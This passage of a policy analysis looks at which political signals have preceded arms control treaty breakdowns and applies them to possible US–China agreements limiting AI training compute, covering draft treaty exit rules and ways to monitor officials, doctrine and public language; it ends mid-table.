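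How governments handle a violation matters as much as the violation itself. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Russian cruise missile were both serious breaches. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union kept discussing the radar until the Soviet Union gave it up. From 2014 to 2018 the United States and Russia held meetings on the missile without result, while officials in Washington increasingly wanted the freedom to deploy such weapons in Asia. The charge itself is a weaker sign of a coming breakdown than whether the accused state offers anything that would settle it and whether the accuser still wants it settled.

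Halted inspections seem a more specific sign, although inspections have also stopped for harmless reasons. INF Treaty inspections ended in May 2001 because the treaty provided for only thirteen years of them, and the treaty lasted another eighteen years. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the parties extended the treaty eleven months later while inspections were still suspended. But the pandemic no longer explained Russia's refusal to allow inspections in August 2022. Russia said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. That may have been partly true, but Russia made no serious effort to settle the problem, and it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November.

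Inspections never resumed after March 2020. An alarm triggered by any halt in inspections would therefore have sounded 35 months before the suspension, and the treaty's extension in the meantime would have seemed to prove it wrong. The signal has to include the reason for the halt. Even then, the evidence that a deliberate refusal predicts an exit comes mainly from this one treaty, and Russia had already been at war in Ukraine for almost six months when it refused inspections.

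### Statistical studies of exit

Historical cases are few and easy to choose badly. Political scientists have worked with larger samples, though mostly of alliances and international organisations.

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) tracks 304 alliances between two states, signed from 1816 to 1989, through 2001. It classes 180 endings as premature: 105 alliances ended because a member broke or renounced them, and 75 because the members replaced them with different obligations. Another 47 ended as scheduled, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 either had not ended or continued under a new agreement with the same obligations. On average, a little under 5 per cent of the alliances in force ended prematurely each year.

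They used a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each kind of ending separately. The quantity it estimates is the hazard, the risk that an alliance ends at a given time if it has lasted until then:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is the underlying hazard, each x is 1 if a given change has occurred since the alliance began and 0 if not, and each β is the estimated strength of that change's effect. For a change in power, β was 0.632. Since exp(0.632) is about 1.88, the hazard rose by 88 per cent. The last column below applies the four results to an assumed yearly risk of 10 per cent.

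| Change | How the authors measured it | Rise in the hazard of premature ending | A 10 per cent yearly risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Either member's share of world power is more than 10 per cent above or below its level at signing | 88% | 18% |
| Political institutions | Either member has moved at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy | 53% | 15% |
| Outside threat | The threat to either member has fallen by more than 30 per cent | 62% | 16% |
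| New alliance | Either member forms an alliance with another state that year | 226% | 29% |

All of these effects except the last are moderate, and Leeds and Savun think the 226 per cent figure is probably misleading. Some states look for a new ally because they already mean to drop the old one, so the new alliance is often a result of the decision to leave. The finding on threat loses statistical significance at other cut-off points. Hazard figures also don't measure how often a signal is a false alarm. In a long alliance, a 10 per cent change in one member's relative power is probably common, and most such changes may have no consequence.

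The finding about power is the most likely to apply to arms limits. A treaty fixes a balance, and a state whose strength has changed has reason to want a different one. The finding about threat probably reverses here. Allies stay together because they fear someone else, so they drift apart when that danger passes. Rivals who limit their weapons fear each other, so they are more likely to abandon the limits when the danger grows. The study also excluded pacts that promised only non-aggression, on the grounds that these require no active cooperation and probably end for other reasons. An arms limit mostly requires each side to refrain from building weapons, so it may resemble those pacts more than the alliances studied.

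Another difficulty is that the study counts an alliance as fulfilled, rather than ended prematurely, when a member declines to renew it on its scheduled date. By that rule, Japan's exit at the end of 1936, the earliest date the Washington treaty allowed, would probably count as fulfilment, and so would New START's expiry if Russia had not suspended the treaty first. Only two of the same ten variables had a significant effect on fulfilment, so the model is worst at explaining lawful exits on a known date.

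The results on treaty design are more encouraging. Alliances that also promised cooperation outside military affairs had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation, and the hazard was about 55 per cent lower for each democratic member. Alliances with a fixed term had a 168 per cent higher hazard of renegotiation. Formal ratification had no significant effect on violation. The study could not rule out that governments chose these features because they already trusted each other.

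Leadership changes are easier to observe than changes in national power. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001, using data on whether a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one. In non-democracies, but not in democracies, such a change was associated with breaking alliances early. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found broadly the same contrast in United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but found that democracies also changed course in trade policy.

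American arms control looks more like trade than like alliances. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty eleven months after the presidency changed parties, Trump left the INF Treaty after another change, and Biden kept New START from expiring two weeks after a third. This is possibly because both American parties supported the main alliances throughout these years, while Republican support for arms treaties had been falling since the late 1990s. The Russian exits fit the alliance pattern no better, because Putin was president in both 2007 and 2023. Japan's decisive change took place among its admirals rather than its prime ministers, so data on national leaders would have missed it.

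The best evidence on threats to leave comes from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses mainly news reports to count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It reports that, by some calculations, about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw are never carried out. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave NATO and the Universal Postal Union, but the United States stayed in both after other governments made concessions.

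Threats to withdraw are useful warnings even though 90 per cent are false alarms, because withdrawals are so rare that a one-in-ten chance is far above the ordinary risk for any one member in any one year. The false-alarm rate is too high to treat a threat as a decision to leave. It also suggests that other members should respond to threats, since many are attempts to bargain. In the same study, states tended to leave after their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when their power was declining, because a declining state will have less to bargain with later. Japan was in roughly that position in 1934, when its planners expected American naval building to erode its relative strength, but the United States was not in 2001.

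They find no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism, and many nationalist or populist governments don't withdraw from anything. This counts against treating angry speeches as a sign of exit. They also find that one country's exit seldom leads others to leave, but that a government in domestic or international turmoil may leave several organisations in a short time. In March 1933, 21 months before giving notice under the naval treaty, Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal nine months before giving notice under the INF Treaty, and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty fourteen months before suspending New START. But the United States also left Open Skies, less than three months before New START was extended.

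The study covers only organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, so none of the arms treaties here would qualify. Leaving an organisation is also easier to reverse than leaving an arms limit. About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later return, but a state that leaves an arms limit may soon have weapons it is unwilling to give up.

### Combining signals: an illustrative calculation

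No single signal is reliable, so an analyst will want to combine several. In the earlier invented example, one signal a little more than doubled a 10 per cent yearly risk of breakdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 10 per cent and each of several signals appears before 70 per cent of breakdowns and in 30 per cent of other years.

Several signals are easier to combine as odds. A 10 per cent risk of breakdown is odds of 1 to 9. Each signal multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, so one signal gives 2.33 to 9, or about 21 per cent. If that signal is absent, the risk falls to between 4 and 5 per cent. Three signals multiply the original odds by about 12.7, which gives 12.7 to 9, or about 59 per cent.

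This holds only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether a breakdown is coming, seeing one signal does not make the others more likely. Suppose instead that after the first signal, each further one follows in 90 per cent of cases before a breakdown and 80 per cent in other years. Each extra signal then multiplies the odds of a breakdown by only 1.125.

| Signals seen | Chance of breakdown if they are independent | Chance if the later ones mostly repeat the first |
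|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 23% |
| 3 | 59% | 25% |

Japan's signals were closer to the right-hand column. The Naval General Staff and its allies were behind the new regulations, the demand for parity and most of the pressure for the retirements, so an observer who counted these as three warnings would have counted one cause three times. The American signals of the late 1990s also shared a source. The Republican senators who wanted to close the arms control agency also wanted a national missile defence, and in October 1999 they voted down a treaty banning nuclear tests. In 2022 and 2023, Russia's nuclear threats, its refusal of inspections and its suspension of New START all followed from the war in Ukraine.

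Signals are stronger evidence together when they have separate causes. Russia's forbidden missile and Bolton's appointment had little to do with each other, so together they were stronger evidence about the INF Treaty's prospects than either was alone. An analyst should ask what produced each signal before adding them up.

The percentages are the weakest part of any such calculation, because nobody has measured how often these signals appear in ordinary years of arms agreements, and there have been too few agreements to measure it well. If the signal in the example appeared in 50 per cent of ordinary years instead of 30, it would raise the estimated risk only from 10 to 13 per cent.

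### Ranking the signals

The ranking below favours signals that come early enough to act on and that seldom appear when an agreement survives. It rests on a handful of cases, and the top three could easily change places. Deliberate refusal of inspections ranks first because it is hard to mistake for routine politics, although the evidence that it comes early is from New START alone. Building ranks low because states build for many reasons, and violence ranks last because it did not predict a breakdown in any case outside Japan.

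| Rank | Signal | Lead time before the four later exits | Visibility | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government refuses inspections without a convincing outside reason | 6 months for New START; too late for the conventional forces treaty | The other government sees it at once | None found, but very few cases; halts in 2001 and 2020 had harmless causes |
| 2 | A president or responsible minister rejects the idea behind the agreement | 79 days to 7 months | Public | Reagan on missile defence in 1983; most threats to leave international organisations |
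| 3 | Opponents gain the posts that control policy on the agreement, or its supporters lose theirs | 10 to 56 months | Public in the United States, if someone tracks names; hard to follow in Russia | Bolton and New START |
| 4 | The same government leaves other agreements | 9 to 14 months, in two cases | Public | New START's extension in 2021 |
| 5 | One side accuses the other of cheating | 21 days to 92 months | Public only when a government chooses to make the charge | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
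| 6 | Military doctrine changes | 12 to 29 months | Partly public, through laws and strategy papers | The Strategic Defense Initiative |
| 7 | A state builds or develops new weapons | 14 to 60 months in two cases; after the exit in one | Budgets and satellites show much of it | The American and Soviet build-up during SALT |
| 8 | Violence against the agreement's supporters | Did not appear | Public | The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 |

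## 2023–2026: AI talks between the United States and China, and how an agreement could end

Nobody can yet apply that ranking to AI, because by early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit it, and the exit rules in those drafts largely determine when an observer should expect trouble. Supporters and critics of such limits both cite the Washington treaty and get some of its dates wrong.

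### What exists so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting resulted from an agreement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made the previous November (DefenseScoop 2024). The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus. Donald Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

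The talks made more progress in September. On the 20th the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The next day, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to the United States. On the 26th, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the visit had resulted in a dialogue on AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

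Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. They match closely, except that the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and the American one to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order to replace it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. American official texts therefore now call all AI "superintelligence", a word that a treaty might need for only the most dangerous kind.

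The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

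China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither commitment. It quotes Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His proposal covers much more than weapons, but it comes from only one of the two leaders. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military commitment would work.

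| Commitment | Who stated it | In writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, next round due in November 2026 | Both governments | Yes, in separate texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, in separate texts |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Not in China's account |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Both leaders, as BigGo Finance reports it | Not in China's account |
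| AI always under human control | Xi | Only in China's account, as a proposal |

None of these restricts how powerful an AI system either country may develop. The military commitment is also less firm than an earlier, narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi both published statements that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A binding limit looked unlikely in the near future. In Shenzhen, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China just before the meeting, BigGo Finance reports. The chip dispute was still unresolved afterwards, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

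It was unclear in early December whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place, and China's account of Shenzhen mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. A dialogue has no exit clause, so a government can end one by not attending. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can keep talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. One of their models is a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. That precedent is less reassuring than they suggest, because China cancelled a round in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the meetings did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue could likewise stop because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

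### How two proposed agreements would end

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train any one AI system, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the upper limit.

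The draft has no end date, because the halt is meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. A member could leave with twelve months' notice but would have to keep cooperating with the others during that time. Without such a duty, the notice period would be the easiest time to prepare in secret. Japan's navy used its two-year notice period to design the *Yamato* class. But the duty only helps if the departing state honours it, and Russia refused inspections under New START while still a member.

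In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts from a similar cap on computing power but wants it to loosen in steps. He calls an event that raises the cap a "relaxation condition" and one that permanently ends the agreement a "termination condition". None of the older treaties he surveys defines the circumstances in which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set out what happens when a member wants to leave before then.

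Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. This would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites.

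If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success without one. That treaty bound its members until the end of 1936. Before then, a power that felt threatened could ask for a conference, and one at war could suspend its obligations, but none could withdraw. Japan left on the earliest date the treaty allowed, so the lack of an early exit may only have postponed the danger.

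Leaving out the clause would not rule out withdrawal either. Finke points to Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave if the circumstances on which it based its consent have changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. He thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. A state that wanted to leave for other reasons could make the same argument, and the others would have to decide whether to believe it.

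### When each exit rule is most dangerous

| Exit rule | What ends the agreement | When the risk is highest | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Nobody replaces it in time | The last year or two | London treaty limits, 1936; New START, 2026 |
| Renewal vote | Too few members agree to extend | The months before the vote | New START's extension, agreed two days before expiry in 2021 |
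| Withdrawal clause | One member gives notice | Any time, especially after a change of government | ABM Treaty, 2001; INF Treaty, 2019 |
| Notice allowed only from a set date | One member gives notice | Around the first date that allows an exit | Washington treaty, 1934; Paris climate agreement, 2019 |

If an agreement has a fixed end date, a government that wants the limits to lapse does not have to give notice of termination. Observers therefore have to watch whether anyone is negotiating a successor. Finke adds that AI developers who felt sure the limits would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare. Much of that preparation, such as collecting data or hiring staff, might be legal, so the agreement could lose much of its effect before it ended.

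A renewal vote gives members a reason to threaten to vote no, because others may offer them something to change their minds. It should therefore produce more false alarms than the other rules. It also gets riskier as more members have a veto. Finke imagines an agreement among China and the 32 members of NATO. If each of the 33 is 98 per cent likely to agree to an extension, and they decide independently, the chance that all agree is 0.98³³, or about 51 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for an agreement between two countries. In practice NATO's members would influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide.

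An agreement with a withdrawal clause could end at any point in its life, and even a small yearly risk adds up over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The alliances that Leeds and Savun studied ended prematurely at a rate of a little under 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, an agreement with no end date would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵) but a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty (0.95²⁰). Limits on AI may be more or less stable than alliances, so these figures only show how much the length of the commitment matters.

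Requiring a reason for withdrawal has not stopped governments from leaving treaties. The ABM Treaty allowed a country to withdraw only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but each country judged that for itself. When the United States withdrew, Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Notice periods are not fully reliable either. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Many members, including the United States, still do not accept that withdrawal as valid.

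The Paris agreement on climate change worked much like the Washington treaty. No member could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and leaving then took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but it could not give notice until 4 November 2019, and did so that day. Other governments had 29 months' warning of the notice, mostly because the rules forced the United States to wait. As with Japan, the date of the notice is poor evidence of when the government decided to leave.

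Finke's conditions for relaxing the cap would create further disputes. Companies would work hard to meet the wording of a condition whether or not AI had become safer. If the members agreed to raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A dispute over loosening the cap could end the agreement even though nobody had wanted to leave it beforehand.

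### The dispute over the naval comparison

*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses Japan's exit to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. It describes two ways a binding agreement can fail. A country can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners remain constrained, as R Street thinks happened when Japan left the naval treaties. Or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. R Street argues that an AI agreement could fail in either way, because nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules, and because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain".

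The essay's naval history is inaccurate. It says Japan began unrestricted construction in 1934, but the limits ended for all five powers at the same time, in 1936. The treaty was also not the main restraint on the American fleet, which was far below the limits because Congress had not paid for more ships.

R Street could have made a better case from what happened next. On 1 January 1937 Britain laid down the battleship *King George V* with the 14-inch guns prescribed by the 1936 treaty, which Japan had not signed. Ten months later Japan began the much more heavily armed *Yamato*. Britain had kept to limits that its rival rejected, but it had accepted them after Japan walked out, and the treaty let its members exceed them if an outsider did. In 1938 the members raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The episode shows the risk of staying in an agreement after a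 rival has left. An escape clause can reduce that risk, though this one came too late for *King George V*.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the stronger precedent for R Street's argument, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while other members complied. (Iraq, which the essay also lists as a cheat, had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991.) But neither that convention nor the Washington treaty provided for routine inspections. The failures of both are as much a reason to demand inspections as to reject an agreement altogether.

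Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check limits on AI training because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Their draft would trace existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The number is so low because that many chips would take years to reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years, while a thousand would need about a month.

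Finke takes a more favourable view of the naval precedent than R Street does. He considers the Washington treaty a relative success, and relevant because it set numerical limits on weapons that nobody had yet designed. His dates are also wrong. He writes that Japan gave notice "at the end of the 24-year period", but it did so less than thirteen years after signing. His figure makes the treaty look almost twice as durable as it was.

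R Street's claim about tonnage is partly right. An AI model's size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is a poor guide to what it can do. But tonnage was also a poor guide to fighting power, which is why Japan tried to make each ship stronger than its American counterpart. The treaties counted tons because warships were large, costly and hard to hide. AI chips are costly too and, in the quantities that matter, fairly hard to hide. R Street's alternative has achieved little so far, since the talks in Geneva and Beijing produced no agreement, though the incident channel may still prove useful.

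### How AI differs from warships

Governments owned the navies, and limits saved them money, which was partly why Hamaguchi wanted the London treaty. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and they expect to earn a great deal from it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Finance ministries, which tended to favour naval limits, might oppose limits on AI. Companies would also have strong reasons to lobby before a renewal vote. But Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

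AI also changes much faster than naval technology did. The Washington treaty's two-year notice was reasonable when a battleship took about four years to build. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. Within a five-year term, either country could change its mind several times about whether an agreement serves its interests. Japan's navy, by contrast, made essentially the same complaint about the ratio from 1922 to 1934.

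Better software makes the same chips more productive, and this is the hardest difference from the naval case to deal with. A 35,000-ton battleship designed in 1937 was better than one designed in 1922, but the improvement was modest compared with AI's. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, the length of Finke's first term, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken 243 times as much computing power (3⁵). Every member could obey the cap while its systems became far more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training. Research is much harder to inspect than chips, and R Street's objection is strongest there.

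## Measuring the political signals for an AI agreement

An observer could track the political signals that preceded Japan's exit under an AI agreement too, but would need to fix the rules for counting them in advance. Otherwise, the observer would be deciding in hindsight what had counted as a warning. The observer would also need a baseline from the day the two governments signed, because officials in both countries already lose their posts, publish competitive strategies and criticise limits without an agreement to leave.

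| Signal | What to count | American sources | Chinese sources | How often new data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Departures from a fixed list of people who negotiated the agreement, advised on it or run it | White House and agency announcements, Senate confirmations, the press | Attendance at talks and party meetings, state media | Daily in the US; in China, often only at major meetings |
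| Doctrine | Official strategies that plan for something the agreement forbids | AI plans, national defence strategies | AI plans, five-year plans, defence white papers | Every one to five years |
| Public language | How far responsible officials reject limits | Speeches, transcripts, hearings | Ministry briefings, Xinhua, the military's newspaper | Daily or weekly |
| Violence | Attacks and threats against people who worked on the agreement | Court and police records, the press | State media, court notices | Irregularly |

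### Removals

The measure begins with a list of names, because a count of all early retirements would have revealed little about the Japanese navy in 1933. In late 2026 the American list would include the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade official Jamieson Greer, who both joined the September talks reported in The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Chinese list would include the vice-premier, He Lifeng, and negotiators from the commerce ministry. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry places the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. A Chinese negotiator could therefore lose his post over a tariff dispute without any change in China's AI policy.

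The list should also cover the agencies that would run an agreement. In the United States, this could be a small Commerce Department centre that tests new AI models for safety. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns to direct it and removed him within days. The Washington Post's sources, quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had left in March.

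A simple count of departures would have given a false alarm. Three people left two AI policy posts in five months, which looks like a purge. But there is no evidence that any of them left over relations with China, and two months after Fall resigned, the two governments agreed to set up their AI dialogue.

Changes at the centre itself may matter more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its test results. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the move might bring the centre more money and attention. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a centre like this had to judge whether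 a Chinese model broke an agreed limit, its independence would matter as much as who directed it. The measure should therefore also record whether each agency has a permanent head, still publishes its results, and controls its own findings.

One American official can also hold several posts. In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he also became interim head of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If Clayton resigned, a count of posts would show three losses, though only one person had left. It will also show a loss when he hands over the cyber office, even though that handover is not a political signal.

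Some people on any list will leave for ordinary reasons. Suppose that the list has twelve names and that one in five officials of similar rank leaves in a normal year. If the departures are independent, the chances are:

- four or more leave: 21 per cent
- five or more leave: 7 per cent
- six or more leave: 2 per cent

Four departures would therefore be unremarkable, but six would need an explanation. The count should exclude departures that follow an election or a party congress, because those events replace many people at once. The next Chinese party congress is due in autumn 2027, when He Lifeng will be 72 and may retire because of his age.

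This test fails in the Chinese military, where removals are so common that a purge of officers who supported an AI agreement would not stand out. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that level later, 41 fall into one of the two groups. If 87 per cent of comparable officers have gone, there is a 19 per cent chance that all twelve people on a list would have gone too (0.87¹²), even if being on the list made no difference.

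The data are also slow and partly inferred. The 65 uncertain cases are inferred from officers missing meetings they should have attended, such as the party plenum of October 2025, which 14 generals and 5 lieutenant generals missed. This method can be wrong about individuals, as with Wang Qiang, a regional commander who went missing and later reappeared, although he then lost his command. Investigations often take months and sometimes a year. Finke's proposal would let a member leave at four months' notice, so China could be out of the agreement before it confirmed that a negotiator had been purged. The database, published by the think tank CSIS (2026), runs to 20 February 2026 and covers only the top two ranks, so it would miss most of the colonels and engineers who would do an agreement's technical work.

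*Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) tests four explanations for the purges: a clean-up of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, an attempt by Xi Jinping to protect his own power, and a broad campaign to make the military ready for war by 2027. It compares them with the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon lists as purged between 2023 and 2025. The factional theory centres on He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the military, who was purged in 2025. Eighteen of the 43 had some career connection with him, and ten had one with his supposed ally Miao Hua. But most had no link to either man, and Xi did not purge the political commissar who had served alongside He Weidong in the Eastern Theater command. Of the 15 officers purged before a speech by Xi in June 2024, 13 came from the missile force or the equipment department, while 21 of the 25 purged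 after it came from elsewhere. Wuthnow concludes that the campaign for readiness explains the pattern best.

The factional evidence is hard to judge without a comparison group. Wuthnow counts an officer as connected if he served in the same command as He Weidong or in the same region at the same time, and many generals who kept their posts may also meet that test. Unless their share is known, 18 out of 43 could be above, below or equal to what chance would produce. Lin and colleagues give politics more weight and argue that corruption charges do not explain the full extent of the purges. Specialists in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* call their own understanding "at best partial".

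None of Wuthnow's four explanations involves AI or arms control, so these removals count as background turnover when monitoring an AI agreement. An analyst could still use his method, but record whether each official had worked on the agreement instead of whether they had a link to He Weidong. The analyst could then compare the share of those officials who left with the share of their colleagues who did.

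Observers could reasonably treat it as a warning if half the officials on the list leave within a year outside any scheduled change, most comparable officials stay, and known critics of the agreement fill the vacant posts. The third condition best distinguishes a factional purge from a corruption case, and observers can check it even when a government gives a false reason for the removals.

A government that knew about the list could keep everyone on it in office and give their work to others. Japan's navy kept Hori Teikichi on its staff for thirteen months without duties. The list should therefore also record who attends the meetings and who signs the documents. This information is harder to get in China, especially for technical advisers. A Reuters headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United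 States, so foreigners have fewer chances to notice that one of them has been sidelined.

### Doctrine

Monitors can check each new strategy document for goals that the state could meet only by breaking the agreement. Under a cap on computing power, that would be a goal that only a system trained above the cap could meet. General hostility is a poor warning, since Japan's defence policy treated war with the United States as inevitable for more than a decade while Japan stayed in the treaties.

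American AI strategy changed a good deal between administrations. Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 sought both American leadership in AI and international rules for it. Donald Trump's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, sought global dominance. China's AI plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's action plan on global AI governance, published three days after Trump's plan, called for international cooperation.

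A fair comparison sets each document against the previous one of the same kind from the same government, because the two countries' plans had different audiences. China wrote its governance plan largely for foreign readers, while the American plan mostly gave instructions to American agencies. At face value, the documents show the United States moving away from limits and China moving towards them. The American change was real when measured against earlier American documents, yet fourteen months later the Trump administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China.

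*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) offers a more systematic method. To find subjects on which the two countries might cooperate, it coded 44 American and Chinese documents for the AI risks they named and the kinds of governance they proposed. The documents included government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. An analyst who repeated the exercise every year with the same categories could see whether a government had stopped treating a risk as a reason for limits. One document makes up more than 2 per cent of such a sample, so small changes would mean little. The analyst would need to score company papers separately, because companies may influence policy but would not be parties to the agreement.

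Governments also update their doctrine slowly. The United States publishes a national defence strategy about every four years. China issued a general defence white paper in 2015 and did not issue another until 2019. Outsiders learn of some Chinese goals only through American reports. Wuthnow, for example, relies on the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military for Xi's aims for 2027, which include being able to win a decisive victory over Taiwan. An American government that wanted to leave an agreement would have a motive to publish the most alarming version of what it knew, so analysts should mark which Chinese goals they know only from Washington.

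A strategy should count as a warning only if it plans for a forbidden system and a law or order also requires an agency to build it. Reagan's missile defence programme would not have met the second condition, because Congress refused to pay for tests that would have broken the ABM Treaty. The missile defence law of 1999 would have met both conditions. The first new American text to examine will probably be the report from Clayton's task force on AI's risks and opportunities, which is due in about February 2027, 120 days from early October.

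### Public language

Foreign minister Hirota Kōki gave the most useful public signal in the Japanese case when he stopped discussing the size of the ratio and questioned having a ratio at all. The table lists the steps from asking for better terms to rejecting any limit, and gives a possible counterpart for each under an agreement that capped the computing power used to train AI.

| Step | Japan | Counterpart under an AI agreement |
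|---|---|---|
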